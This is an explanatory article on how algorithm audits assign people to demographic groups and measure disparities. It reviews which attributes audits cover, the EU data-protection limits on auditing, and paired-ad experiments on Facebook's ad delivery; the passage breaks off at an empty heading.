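# Demographic Attributes in Algorithm Audits: How Gender, Age, Race, Nationality, Class, Sexuality and Religion Are Measured

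## What a demographic audit is and how people are assigned to groups

An algorithm audit is an empirical test of an algorithmic system for problematic behaviour. Auditors usually work without access to the system's code, so they vary its inputs, record its outputs and look for harmful patterns. A demographic audit is an algorithm audit that divides people by a group attribute, such as gender, age or religion, and compares what happens to the resulting groups. Researchers have run such audits on search engines, advertising systems, image generators and language models. They rarely start with a list of people's gender, ethnicity or age, so they have to assign people to groups themselves, and their findings depend on how they do it.

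Researchers define "audit" in different ways. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021), a review of 62 audits, defines one as "an empirical study investigating a public algorithmic system for potential problematic behavior". *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024), a later review of 176 audits, keeps that wording but counts only systems that ordinary people can use directly, which excludes police face recognition, for example. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of how auditors check forensic DNA software, adopts a wider definition that covers any independent assessment aimed at accountability, whatever its method. Most demographic audits in the research literature fit the narrower, empirical definition.

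### From housing tests to algorithm audits

The method grew out of research on American housing. In the 1940s and 1950s, civic organisations and researchers worked together to document racial discrimination, before civil rights had statutory protection (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, 2021). Oh and Yinger (2015) date the first paired tests of housing markets to the 1950s. *Measuring Housing Discrimination in a National Study* (National Research Council, 2002) describes the basic design. A white tester and a minority tester, matched on everything relevant to the transaction, such as age and income, each inquire about a home under nearly the same conditions. If the agent offers the white tester more flats, income cannot be the reason. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) used the method in national studies released in 1977, 1989, 2000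 and 2012, the last of which included 8,047 paired tests (HUD, *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies*, 2014).

Two human testers never match perfectly. Researchers can't randomly assign race to a tester, and testers who know the purpose of a study may behave as if they expect to be rejected. Correspondence studies avoid much of this by sending employers fictitious applications that differ only in the cue of interest. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements, sending four résumés to each employer, and found that applicants with Black-sounding names heard back far less often than those with white-sounding names.

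Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed applying the same method to internet platforms. They described five designs: reading the code, collecting data from ordinary users, scraping (sending automated queries and saving the answers), running "sock puppets" (programs that pose as users), and paying a crowd of real people to act as testers. They thought the paid crowd was the most promising, but scraping has been more common in practice. Urman and colleagues count 87 audits that scraped without simulating any particular user, 48 that simulated one, and 32 that used a crowd.

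Auditing algorithms instead of landlords changed what an audit can establish. A housing study samples many landlords to estimate how common discrimination is, while an algorithm audit usually examines one company's product. Sandvig and colleagues observed that this makes it closer to an investigative report than to a survey. Many algorithm audits are also not experiments. Vecchione and colleagues point out that a social-science audit by definition manipulates something, but researchers now use "audit" for studies that only observe a system's output.

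### Discrimination and misrepresentation

Demographic audits look for two harms. Discrimination means that groups get different outcomes. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found that Facebook advertisements for careers in science and technology reached fewer women than men, even though the targeting was gender-neutral. Misrepresentation means that a system portrays a group wrongly or leaves it out. When Safiya Noble searched Google for "black girls", five of the top ten results were sexualised or pornographic. Bandy treats both harms as discrimination, the first "through allocation" and the second "through representation". Urman and colleagues code them separately and find that audits of gender study misrepresentation more often than discrimination.

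Distinguishing discrimination audits from misrepresentation audits is useful because they apply demographic categories to different people. A discrimination audit categorizes the people the system acts on, such as job seekers or people scrolling past an advertisement, while a misrepresentation audit categorizes the people in the output, whoever is searching.

Some cases can involve both how people are portrayed and what happens to them. Latanya Sweeney ran 2,184 name searches and found that advertisements suggesting an arrest record tended to appear beside names associated with Black people. Bandy classifies this as a problem of representation, because the advertisement reflects badly on the person named no matter who is searching. But that person could also lose a job opportunity if an employer sees the advertisement and rejects them because of it.

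### Five ways to attach a category

Both kinds of audit have four steps. The auditors choose an attribute, then a category scheme, which is the list of values they will allow for that attribute, such as "woman, man" or "Asian, Black, Hispanic, White". They assign one of those values to each case, which may be a person, a photograph, a name or a prompt. Then they compare the groups.

Most of the difficulty comes from assigning the value to each person, because there are five quite different ways to do it. As an example, a fictional Floridian named Teresa Santos has a father who came from Manila and a white American mother.

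| Category | Where it comes from | Teresa's value |
|---|---|---|
| Self-identified | Teresa chooses it herself | Asian |
| Recorded | A file holds it: on the voter register she ticked a box at eighteen and never changed it | Multiracial |
| Perceived | An annotator or a classifier assigns it from her photograph or voice | White |
| Inferred | A statistical model estimates it from her surname and neighbourhood | Hispanic |
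| Signalled | An auditor plants a cue, here her name on a fictitious CV | Hispanic, or Asian if the CV also lists a Filipino students' society |

Nobody in the table has made a slip. Each method has its own costs, and Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, compare three of them. Asking people probably gives the most accurate labels but leaves many gaps, because plenty of people decline to answer. Paying annotators fills the gaps at some loss of accuracy, costs too much for large datasets, and fails outright for attributes that do not show: no annotator can read sexuality off a face. Inference carries the greatest risk of error when used alone, yet it is extremely common, partly because in many domains the law forbids a company to ask for the attribute but not to use an estimate of it in checking for discrimination. (The best-known recipe, BISG, works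 from surname and place of residence.)

A recorded category is limited to the options on the form. Signalling a category gives auditors full control and requires no real person, but it works only if the system or employer notices the cue and infers nothing else from it. A first name, for example, can suggest social class as well as race. The strength of the cue also matters. In the 2012 housing study, agents were more likely to treat Black and Asian renters adversely when the renters' race was easier to identify from their name or speech.

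The right category depends on how the harm would come about. Suppose a landlord favours people who look white, and so treats Teresa well, who looks white but identifies as Asian. An audit based on self-identification counts her good treatment towards the Asian group, which shrinks the measured gap. An audit based on perceived race would avoid this error. Andrus and Villeneuve likewise see a use for small, carefully labelled datasets where discrimination is likely to depend on perceived gender or race. If a platform acts on a profile field instead, the recorded category is the right one, even if it describes the person badly.

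### Measuring the gap

A disparity is the gap between two groups' outcomes, and auditors can express it in two basic ways. For example, a hiring tool might put forward 120 of 1,000 male applicants (12%) and 80 of 1,000 female applicants (8%).

- Difference in rates: 12% − 8% = 4 percentage points.
- Ratio of rates: 8% ÷ 12% = 0.67.

People often misread the ratio because the percentage difference depends on which group is the baseline. Among these 2,000 people, the men's rate is 50% higher than the women's, so the women's rate is a third lower than the men's.

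The difference and the ratio can also suggest different levels of disparity. If the rates were 62% for men and 58% for women, the difference would still be 4 points, but the ratio would rise to 0.94, making the gap look minor. The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditors count. In the original example, the *rejection* rate is 92% for women and 88% for men, a ratio of just 1.05, though the difference is still 4 points. The difference translates directly into people (40 more women put forward per 1,000 if women had the men's rate), whereas the ratio better shows unequal chances of getting something scarce. Readers can calculate both measures if an audit reports each group's rate.

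Housing studies report gaps both in percentage points and as relative percentages. In the 2012 tests, white renters were 9 percentage points more likely than Black renters to hear about more available units, and Black homebuyers heard about 17% fewer homes than white homebuyers. These figures are on different scales, so comparing them doesn't show whether the gap was larger in the rental or the sales market.

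Results in paired tests can also differ by chance, for example because a flat was let between the two testers' inquiries. HUD therefore distinguishes a gross measure, the share of tests in which the white tester did better, from a net measure, which subtracts the share in which the minority tester did better. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. In a companion study of email inquiries, landlords favoured heterosexual couples over gay couples in 15.9% of tests and over lesbian couples in 15.6%, but only the result for gay couples remained statistically significant on the net measure. The net measure may, however, understate discrimination, because some of the cases it cancels out may be real discrimination in both directions.

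### Choosing a benchmark

A discrimination audit compares outcomes between groups, while a misrepresentation audit needs a benchmark that the auditors choose. If 30% of the pictures of an occupation show women, the auditors can't tell whether women are misrepresented until they decide what the share should have been. They usually choose either equal shares or the real composition of the workforce.

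*Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) compares Google's images of occupations with two benchmarks, equal shares of women and men and the actual US workforce. Occupations were scored from −1 (all women) to 1 (all men), with 0 for equal shares. Across 685 occupations, the images averaged 0.15 and the workforce averaged 0.08. The images therefore lean male by 0.15 relative to equal shares but by 0.07 relative to the workforce, so roughly half the apparent bias reflects the labour market.

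The measured gender gap also depends on which workforce statistics an audit uses for comparison. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compared generated pictures with labour data for 75 professions. For stereotypically male jobs, the share of men in the pictures was 11.94 percentage points higher than in US statistics and 8.48 points higher than in global statistics. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) used Finnish figures and warned that some professions would fall into a different group in another country.

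Matching a prompt to an official job title also takes judgement. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) matched "scientist" to a broad US category that is 48% female. That category includes both physicists, about 20% of whom are women, and psychologists, about 75% of whom are women. If a generator drew scientists as physicists and showed women in a fifth of the pictures, it would look heavily biased compared with the broad category but accurate compared with physicists alone.

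The benchmark can also determine which categories an audit uses. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), an audit of the fictional workers that four language models invented for 41 occupations, limited gender to two categories and race or ethnicity to four so that its results could be compared with US labour statistics. The comparison therefore excluded anyone outside those categories.

An audit can avoid relying on official statistics by searching for a word that doesn't name a job. *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (2022) searched for the local word for "person" in 37 countries and measured the ratio of man- to woman-presenting images in the first 100 results. This also avoided a problem in languages such as Spanish, where the searcher must type either *el doctor* or *la doctora*, so the query itself specifies a gender.

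### One audit from start to finish

Most occupation audits are modeled on Kay, Matuszek and Munson's *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015). The paper sorted people into two gender categories because its benchmark, data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, has two.

From the Bureau's 535 occupations, the researchers kept 96 that they could turn into a plain search term. They excluded "tailor", because people use a different word for a woman, and unwieldy categories such as "miscellaneous media and communication workers". In July 2013 they downloaded the top 100 Google images for each remaining term and had three crowdworkers label the gender of the people in every image. They used the majority label and discarded images without one. This method measures perceived gender, and it didn't work for every occupation. They dropped firefighters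 because the annotators reached a majority on only 64% of the images, many of which showed dark silhouettes in uniform that some annotators labelled male anyway. They also dropped hairdressers, because most images included a client. They considered asking annotators which person was the hairdresser, but realized that the answers might reflect the stereotype they wanted to measure. They ended up with 45 occupations.

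Women made up 11% of the people in search results for "CEO" and 27% of US chief executives, according to the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015). Their share of the results was 16 percentage points below their share of the job (a ratio of 0.41) and 39 points below an equal share of 50% (a ratio of 0.22). Kay and colleagues listed matching reality, balancing the genders and leaving the exaggeration alone as options for search engines, but took no position on which was right.

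Across all 45 occupations, they used a regression to estimate that a job with 50% women would show about 45% women in its images (95% confidence interval 38.9% to 48.2%), though their reported odds ratio of 0.77 implies about 43.5%. They also found weaker evidence (p = 0.06) that results exaggerate stereotypes, so that male-dominated jobs look even more male.

Counting the people in each group misses part of the harm. Many of the women in the construction-worker results were sexualised caricatures, but each still added to the count of women represented. Kay and colleagues needed a separate study, with ratings for words such as "professional" and "inappropriate", to detect this.

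Later audits changed some of these steps. Pew Research Center (2018) replaced the annotators with a machine-vision classifier and covered 105 occupations. Guilbeault and colleagues returned to human coders for 3,495 occupations and social roles, then ran a classifier on the same images. Women were more underrepresented in the classifier's results than in the coders'. Coders could answer "non-binary", but the analysis excluded those judgements, which were 2% of the total. The team repeated the work on pictures of celebrities whose self-identified gender they knew, and the main findings held. *An Image of Society* (2021) added race. Where people of colour made up 22% of an occupation, they made up 16% of the people in its images. Where women made up 50% of the workforce, they made up 42% of the people in the images, almost the same as in 2013.

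Audits now test image generators the same way, with mixed results. In *The Digital Mirror*, the share of women in Ideogram's pictures fell within the real range for every group of occupations, while DALL·E 3 showed women in only 3.2% of its pictures of gender-balanced jobs. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) gave Midjourney only the names of 67 occupations and got a woman for 11 of them, although women are 47.1% of employed people in the country used for comparison.

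In all these audits, researchers pick the queries by hand, which *Perceptions in Pixels* identifies as a limitation. The CEO figures describe what Google returned for one word. How many people see the skewed page depends on how often they search for that word, which has to be measured separately.

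## Which attributes are audited and why the list is short

The occupation audits described above nearly all measure gender, and a few add race. Other demographic audits make similar choices. Urman and colleagues counted the attributes in 176 audits of online platforms, covering work up to the end of 2024. Only 46 of the audits, about a quarter, examined a group attribute at all. Most of the others looked at problems such as misinformation or harmful content. Among the 46, gender appears in 38, age and race in 17 each, socio-economic status in 5, nationality in 4, and sexuality and religion in 3 each. (The numbers add up to more than 46 because many audits covered several attributes.)

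The smallest counts overstate how much attention those attributes receive, because a single study is counted under socio-economic status, nationality, sexuality and religion. Without it, only two audits of religion and two of sexuality would remain. The count for age probably overstates interest in that attribute too. Every audit of age also covered gender, while twelve audits studied gender alone, which suggests that researchers mostly add age to a study they were already doing.

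Disability is missing from the list because Urman and colleagues found no audit of it among the 176. They added each attribute when they came across a study that used it, rather than working from a fixed list.

### How far to trust the counts

Urman and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, with an expanded version of Bandy's search terms. They screened the titles and abstracts of 3,590 papers, read 280 in full and kept 176. When they compared their coding, they agreed perfectly on group attributes but only 80% of the time on language, so the attribute counts are more reliable than the language counts.

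They searched one database, and only in English. As a check, they also searched in German, French, Spanish, Italian, Russian and Mandarin Chinese, and found no empirical audits. The restriction to public-facing platforms probably matters more, because class and disability are likely to count in the internal software of employers, banks and welfare offices.

Generative AI is the largest gap, with only 13 of the 176 audits examining it. Urman and colleagues think the true number is higher, because people who test language models often don't call their work an audit, so a search for audits misses it.

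### Counts for language models and fairness research

*Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviews 189 papers about bias in AI systems and language models, published over ten years at four major research venues. Gender appears in 151 of them (80%), race or ethnicity in 57 (30%), age in 39 (21%), religion in 36 (19%) and nationality in 25 (13%). Fifty-eight papers studied only gender. Only a handful went beyond the usual attributes, for example to study caste or people who stutter.

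Many of these papers aren't audits in the sense used here, since 163 of the 189 propose a new benchmark or a new way to reduce bias. For two of the four venues, Ghosh and Wilson screened only the first 250 results from Google Scholar. They collected the papers in January 2025, so the count excludes the many audits of language models since then. Still, gender's share is almost the same as in the platform audits (83%), although the two reviews drew on different literatures.

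Counts like these affect what people believe about AI systems. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a review of medical studies, reports that gender and racial biases are particularly common. That may be true, but a review can only cover biases that researchers have tested for. If few of them test for religious bias, it will seem rare whether or not it is.

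In *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Lenders and Oloo (2024) covered a much larger set of 1,570 papers from computer science and law. They labelled each paper from its title and abstract, and gave it a demographic label only if it focused on a particular group. A paper that tested a new method on a standard dataset, with sex and race as the protected variables, counted as having no demographic focus. By this strict standard, most fairness papers had no demographic focus, though the share that did rose from between 2% and 6% in 2017–2019 to about 10% in 2023. Race and gender were the most common focuses, while disability had 8 papers in fifteen years.

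Lenders and Oloo had labels for age, disability, gender, race and combinations of attributes, but none for religion, nationality, class or sexuality. They put papers on those subjects under "other", so the review has no separate counts for them. There were probably few such papers, since they based their labels on recurring themes.

### What the law protects

Some attributes get more attention than others, which would not be a problem if the neglected ones mattered less. Anti-discrimination law offers a rough check on whether they do, because it records which attributes governments have agreed to protect. In *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) took protected attributes from six human rights instruments, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and its African, Arab and Southeast Asian counterparts, and from US law on fair lending and EU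 law on fair hiring. They then checked which of these attributes appear in 36 tabular datasets (one row per person or case) used in fairness research, and which ones researchers had analysed.

Religion was missing from all 36 datasets. Three contained information on disability or health, and no experiment used it. Socio-economic information was more common, but researchers often ignored it.

The table below sets their list of laws beside the two counts of research. A dash means that Ghosh and Wilson give no total.

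| Attribute | Bodies of law that name it (of 8) | Platform audits (of 46) | AI bias papers (of 189) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 8 | 38 | 151 |
| Race | 8 | 17 | 57 |
| Religion | 8 | 3 | 36 |
| National origin or nationality | 6 | 4 | 25 |
| Socio-economic status | 6 | 5 | – |
| Disability | 5 | 0 | – |
| Age | 4 | 17 | 39 |
| Sexual orientation | 3 | 3 | – |

The number of laws protecting an attribute is a crude measure of its importance. Sexual orientation scores low because many governments refuse to protect it, and gay people may need audits even more in those places. But the crudeness of the measure does not easily explain why platform audits cover age almost six times as often as religion, when all eight bodies of law protect religion and only four protect age.

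Simson and colleagues argue that audits of race do not already cover religion, even though the two overlap. Religious and ethnic discrimination can compound each other, and racial categories can hide a religious group. The US government, for example, has long classified people from the Middle East and North Africa as white, so an audit using the usual American categories would count many Muslims in the majority group.

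### US law and public debate

A common explanation for the short list is that researchers took it from American public life, and much of the evidence fits. Of the 17 audits of race in Urman and colleagues' review, 11 covered only the United States. Public scandals also seem to influence research. Lenders and Oloo noticed that papers on criminal justice multiplied after ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. Papers on employment followed the news in 2018 that Amazon had scrapped a recruiting tool that favoured men.

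Regulation also helps keep the list short. According to *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), prominent audits of language models' decisions examine high-stakes settings such as hiring, which regulators also focus on. New York City requires audits of certain hiring tools and makes employers report the ratio between groups' selection rates. The federal four-fifths rule treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so the hiring tool in the earlier example, with a ratio of 0.67, would be flagged. Auditors need to know each applicant's group to calculate these ratios, so they tend to audit attributes that employers already record.

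But American law can't be the whole explanation, because it protects more attributes than researchers study. US fair lending law covers religion and disability as well as race and sex. The difference comes from which attributes the law requires companies to record. Simson and colleagues give the example of the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, which requires mortgage lenders to collect demographic data so that others can check for discrimination, but doesn't include religion. It is illegal for a lender to discriminate against Muslims, but researchers have no public file they could use to check whether one does.

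### Where researchers work

The list may reflect American concerns because many of the researchers work in the United States. Of the 176 platform audits, 96 had at least one author at a US institution, and 100 included data from the United States. Germany came second on both counts, with authors on 32 audits and data in 24. English dominates even more, featuring in 132 audits, compared with 15 for German, 5 for Chinese and none for Hindi, which 609 million people speak.

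About 49% of online content is in English, which explains part of this skew, but English accounts for 75% of the audits. Other counts show a similar skew. *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023) examined 128 papers published between 2018 and 2022 at FAccT, a leading fairness conference, and found that 84% drew participants only from Western countries and 63% only from the United States. In Lenders and Oloo's collection, 82 titles or abstracts mention the United States, 60 Europe, 9 China, 7 India and 3 Africa.

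But where researchers are based explains less than these totals suggest. Researchers in Switzerland contributed to 15 platform audits, but no audit focused on Switzerland. Dutch institutions contributed to 14, and nearly all the audits that included the Netherlands did so as part of a larger comparison between countries. Seven audits covered Russia, but none had an author based there. A Swiss team that wants to publish in English and compare its results with earlier work has good reasons to search Google in English and use the categories its readers know.

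Urman and colleagues don't break the attributes down by the authors' location, so it is harder to say whether researchers in other countries would choose different ones. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, which tested three Chinese language models on medical tasks, suggests they might. Its attributes were sex, ethnicity, education, income and health insurance. The last three concern socio-economic status, and none of them is on the usual list. The medical subject may explain their inclusion as well as the country does, since income and insurance affect medical care in many places.

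### Available data and visible attributes

Researchers often give a more practical reason. Ghosh and Wilson found that the most common justification for studying gender was that large datasets with gender labels already exist. Gender is even easier to test in language models. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) describes a family of tests built from pairs of sentences that differ only in a pronoun. Changing "he" to "she" is quick and leaves the rest of the sentence alone, but religion can't be tested this way because English pronouns don't indicate it.

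Missing data explain the neglect of religion in the 36 datasets very well and the neglect of disability fairly well, but not the neglect of class. Simson and colleagues found that the datasets often contain socio-economic information, but that researchers treat it as something to predict or as an ordinary input. In the most popular dataset, Adult, the standard task is to predict a person's income, so researchers can hardly treat income as the protected attribute too. Simson and colleagues also suspect that class is neglected because people tend to see wealth, unlike race, as earned and therefore as a fair basis for decisions such as whether to grant a loan.

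Disability is also difficult to audit because one hiring process can fail disabled people in different ways, as Lenders and Oloo describe. An applicant with a visual impairment may need more time for an online test. Someone with a history of illness may have gaps in their CV, which an algorithm may count against them. Software that analyses video interviews may work for both applicants but fail one with a speech impairment. An auditor who put all three into a single "disabled" group could miss these problems, because averaging the group's results can hide them. Simson and colleagues think researchers may avoid disability partly for fear of oversimplifying it, which is a reasonable concern, although leaving disability out is a much greater simplification.

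Visibility is the explanation that best fits the platform audits. Gender, age and race are the three most common attributes, and the three that an annotator can try to read from a photograph. Religion, sexuality and class usually don't show. If visibility matters, these hidden attributes should become more common when auditors don't have to detect them in real people, and there are some signs of this. All four platform audits of nationality examined how search engines portray groups. Religion appears in only three of the platform audits (7%) but in 19% of Ghosh and Wilson's papers, and anyone who tests a language model can type the word "Muslim" into a prompt. This evidence is only suggestive, because three audits are very few and the two collections differ in other ways. But Simson and colleagues describe the same split, noting that researchers have studied how language models portray Muslims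 but have neglected whether algorithms deny Muslims loans or jobs.

Gender appears in 80% of the papers in Ghosh and Wilson's review. Visibility can't explain this, because a researcher can type "Buddhist" as easily as "woman". Habit probably explains some of the imbalance. A researcher who picks gender can reuse existing datasets, compare results with dozens of earlier papers and expect reviewers to understand the choice, and each new gender paper strengthens these reasons for the next researcher.

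Some researchers defend the habit by treating gender as a test case whose results should carry over to other kinds of bias. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. It tested how eleven language models reacted to a person's gender, race and religious appearance, and calculated the average size of the bias for each. Four of the models show how much the pattern varies.

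| Model | Religious appearance | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.433 | 0.153 | 0.077 |
| DeepSeek | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.193 |
| Ui-TARS | 0.263 | 0.043 | 0.193 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.007 |

Ui-TARS and Llama-4-Maverick reacted equally weakly to gender, so an audit of gender alone would have rated them the same. But Ui-TARS reacted about five times as strongly to religious appearance. Some of the difference between attributes could come from the cues, since religious dress may stand out more in a description than a word that indicates gender. The cues wouldn't explain the difference between the two models, because both received the same ones.

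### European limits on sensitive data

In Europe, data protection law makes it harder to audit attributes beyond the usual ones. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data. As *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) explains, these include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not age or gender. A company may therefore hold its customers' ages but have no lawful way to find out whether it treats Jewish customers worse than others.

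The GDPR only partly explains why the list is short. It restricts the use of data on religion, sexuality and health, which are rarely audited, but not on gender and age, which are commonly audited. But audits cover race as often as age, even though the GDPR restricts data on ethnicity (most of those audits are from the US, where the GDPR seldom applies). Hardly anyone audits income, although it isn't a special category under the GDPR. Simson and colleagues also conclude that data protection doesn't fully account for the gaps. The GDPR also doesn't prevent auditors from using invented people, because a request for a chatbot to write a story about a Muslim doctor, for example, doesn't reveal any real person's religion.

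The restriction matters when auditors need to know how a system treats real people. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht*, note that the United Kingdom made an exception for fighting discrimination and that the Dutch government announced plans for a similar one in 2020. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 allowed companies to process special categories of data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. *It's complicated* (2025) stresses that the EU exception applied only to high-risk systems, the Act's term for AI in sensitive uses such as recruitment. It also covered providers, the organisations that develop a system, but not deployers, the organisations that use one.

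The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) deleted that article and inserted a broader Article 4a, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an overview by the privacy association IAPP. Providers of high-risk systems keep their exception. Deployers of those systems now have one too, as do providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models, if the bias they are looking for is likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination. The new article permits these additional organisations to check for bias but doesn't require them to.

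An organisation may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. It must limit reuse of the data, protect them with strong security measures such as replacing names with codes, and control and document who has access. It may not share the data with other parties. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first, and record why it needed the data.

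A bank that bought a credit-scoring system may want to know whether the system disadvantages Muslims. As a deployer, the bank couldn't rely on the old exception, but it can rely on the new one, Article 4a. A university that wants to investigate the same bank can't, because Article 4a mentions only providers and deployers. The university needs another legal basis, such as the explicit consent of the people concerned. On a plain reading, the bank can't use Article 4a to share its data with the university either, and once the bank has deleted the data, nobody can repeat the analysis.

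The EU has widened access to sensitive data for companies, but companies ran only three of the 176 audits in Urman and colleagues' review. This is a serious limitation for the kind of research described here.

The rules may change again. On 21 October 2026 the member states agreed on their position on a separate law, the data omnibus. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the law would weaken data protection and release personal data for AI training.

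### Should auditors collect more sensitive data?

One reason to collect data on more attributes is that an audit without them can miss a large gap affecting a small group. Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, of whom 500 are Muslim. It approves 225 of the Muslims (45%) and 5,775 of the others (61%). Without data on religion, this gap of 16 percentage points is hidden in the overall approval rate of 60%, which is within one point of the rate for non-Muslims.

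*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls removing sensitive attributes an ineffective way to make a system fair, because other information can stand in for them. Ghosh and Wilson discuss a system in Los Angeles that scored homeless people's need for housing and rated white adults as more vulnerable than Black or Latino adults. They argue that deleting race from the data wouldn't have solved the problem, because racial inequality had already shaped the applicants' lives and therefore their answers. Deleting race would also have made the disparity harder to find.

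Sensitive data can also help the people they describe. Lenders and Oloo give the example of an employer that knows which disabilities its applicants have. The employer could allow more time for a test or set its software to ignore a gap in a CV.

The strongest reason against collecting more is that the data can endanger the people they describe. A list that lets a company check whether it treats gay employees fairly also lets the company, or anyone who steals the list, identify them. Nobody can take back that information after a leak. Lenders and Oloo report that many disabled people may prefer not to disclose their disability for fear of abuse. Such reluctance also weakens the audit. If half of the 500 Muslim applicants decline to answer, the auditor has 250 cases left, and those who declined may be the ones with the most reason to expect bad treatment.

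Another objection, raised in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, is that the vague terms of the AI Act's original exception leave companies to judge for themselves what the law requires, and that some may use bias testing as a pretext for collecting data they want anyway. Article 4a keeps the same conditions but makes the exception available to many more companies, so the criticism now carries more weight. Mondaq reported that in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities supported the amendment's general aim but listed the use of sensitive data for bias detection among their key concerns.

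Some methods don't use sensitive data. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* uses a tool that searches, without demographic labels, for groups of similar cases that an algorithm treats differently from the rest. Auditors can use the results to decide which groups to investigate, but they still need information about religion to know whether the people in a flagged group are mostly Muslim.

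Collecting demographic data is both most dangerous and most needed when a system makes decisions about real people. In those cases, a small, voluntary and short-lived dataset seems easier to defend than either a permanent register or no data at all, especially if independent researchers can use it. This dilemma rarely arises in audits of how search engines and language models portray people, because auditors can add religion, disability or class to a list of prompts without collecting personal data.

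## Advertising audits: groups from records and statistical inference

Auditors who test an advertising platform have to work with real users but are not told who they are, so they must establish the users' gender, age or race from whatever records are available.

Online advertising has two stages. First the advertiser writes an ad, picks a target audience and sets a budget. Then the platform chooses who within that audience sees the ad, a step known as ad delivery. Each time someone opens a page with room for an ad, the platform holds an instant auction among the ads aimed at that person. The highest bid doesn't always win. According to Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Meta, the owner of Facebook, ranks the ads like this:

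total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Suppose an employer bids $2 per click, and Meta predicts a 3% chance that a man will click and a 1% chance that a woman will. The bid times the predicted chance, plus a quality score of 0.01, makes the ad worth 0.07 for the man and 0.03 for the woman. If a rival ad is worth 0.05 for each of them, only the man would see the employer's ad, even though the employer targeted both equally.

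Prices can also skew delivery. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, ran the same Facebook ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The smallest budgets reached an audience that was more than 55% male, and the largest reached one that was less than 45% male. A likely reason is that other advertisers compete harder for women, so an ad with a small budget loses more of the auctions to reach them.

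### Buying ads in pairs

Outside auditors see only what any advertiser sees. They buy ads, choose the audience and read the platform's delivery report. They can infer little from a single ad. If 60% of the people who saw a job ad were men, more men may have been online that day, or other advertisers may have outbid the auditors for women.

To control for competition and time of day, Ali and colleagues ran several ads at the same time, with the same budget and target audience. These factors then affected all the ads equally, so any difference between the ads' audiences must come from how the platform treats their content. They always compared the ads' audiences with each other rather than with an even split.

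Facebook's delivery report breaks the audience down by age, gender and region. The gender figures come from what users enter in their profiles. In the study by Ali and colleagues, Facebook listed at most 1% of the audience as "uncategorized". The report has no field for race, so the researchers inferred it from region. They used North Carolina's public voter register, which includes names, addresses and race, to build target lists in which each region contained voters of only one race.

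| Region | Audience A | Audience B |
|---|---|---|
| Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham | 400,000 white voters | 400,000 Black voters |
| Charlotte, Greensboro, Greenville–New Bern and Greenville–Spartanburg | 400,000 Black voters | 400,000 white voters |

The researchers uploaded a list of names, which Facebook matched to accounts. If the report showed that someone in Charlotte had seen the ad, the researchers counted that person as Black in Audience A and as white in Audience B. Reversing the regions helps separate race from local tastes. If people in Charlotte happened to like luxury flats, with Audience A alone their preference would look like a racial difference.

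This design uses recorded race and covers only registered voters. Ali and colleagues used only those recorded as Black or white (93% of the register), so their results don't cover Asian users, for example. About 10% of the ads' audience was outside the chosen regions, perhaps because people had moved or were travelling, and the researchers had to exclude them. At Facebook's request, they changed their chart label from "white users" to "estimated" white users, which is a fair description.

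Ali and colleagues advertised eleven kinds of job, with five different pictures for each. The audience was up to 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, up to 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and up to 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. The audiences for housing ads also differed by race, with an estimated 27% white users for luxury rentals and 49% for cheap houses to buy. These results are for particular ads, and Ali and colleagues warn that other ads for lumberjacks might reach a different audience.

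Facebook had argued in court that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". When HUD accused the company of housing discrimination, it replied that the department had "no evidence" that ad delivery played a part. But in one experiment, Ali and colleagues took pictures that stereotypically appeal to men or to women and made them 98% transparent, so that users saw only a white square. When the ads targeted the whole United States, the "male" squares reached an audience about 58% male and the "female" squares one about 44% male. Since users couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, Facebook's software probably analysed the image files and chose the audience accordingly.

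### Jobs with the same qualifications

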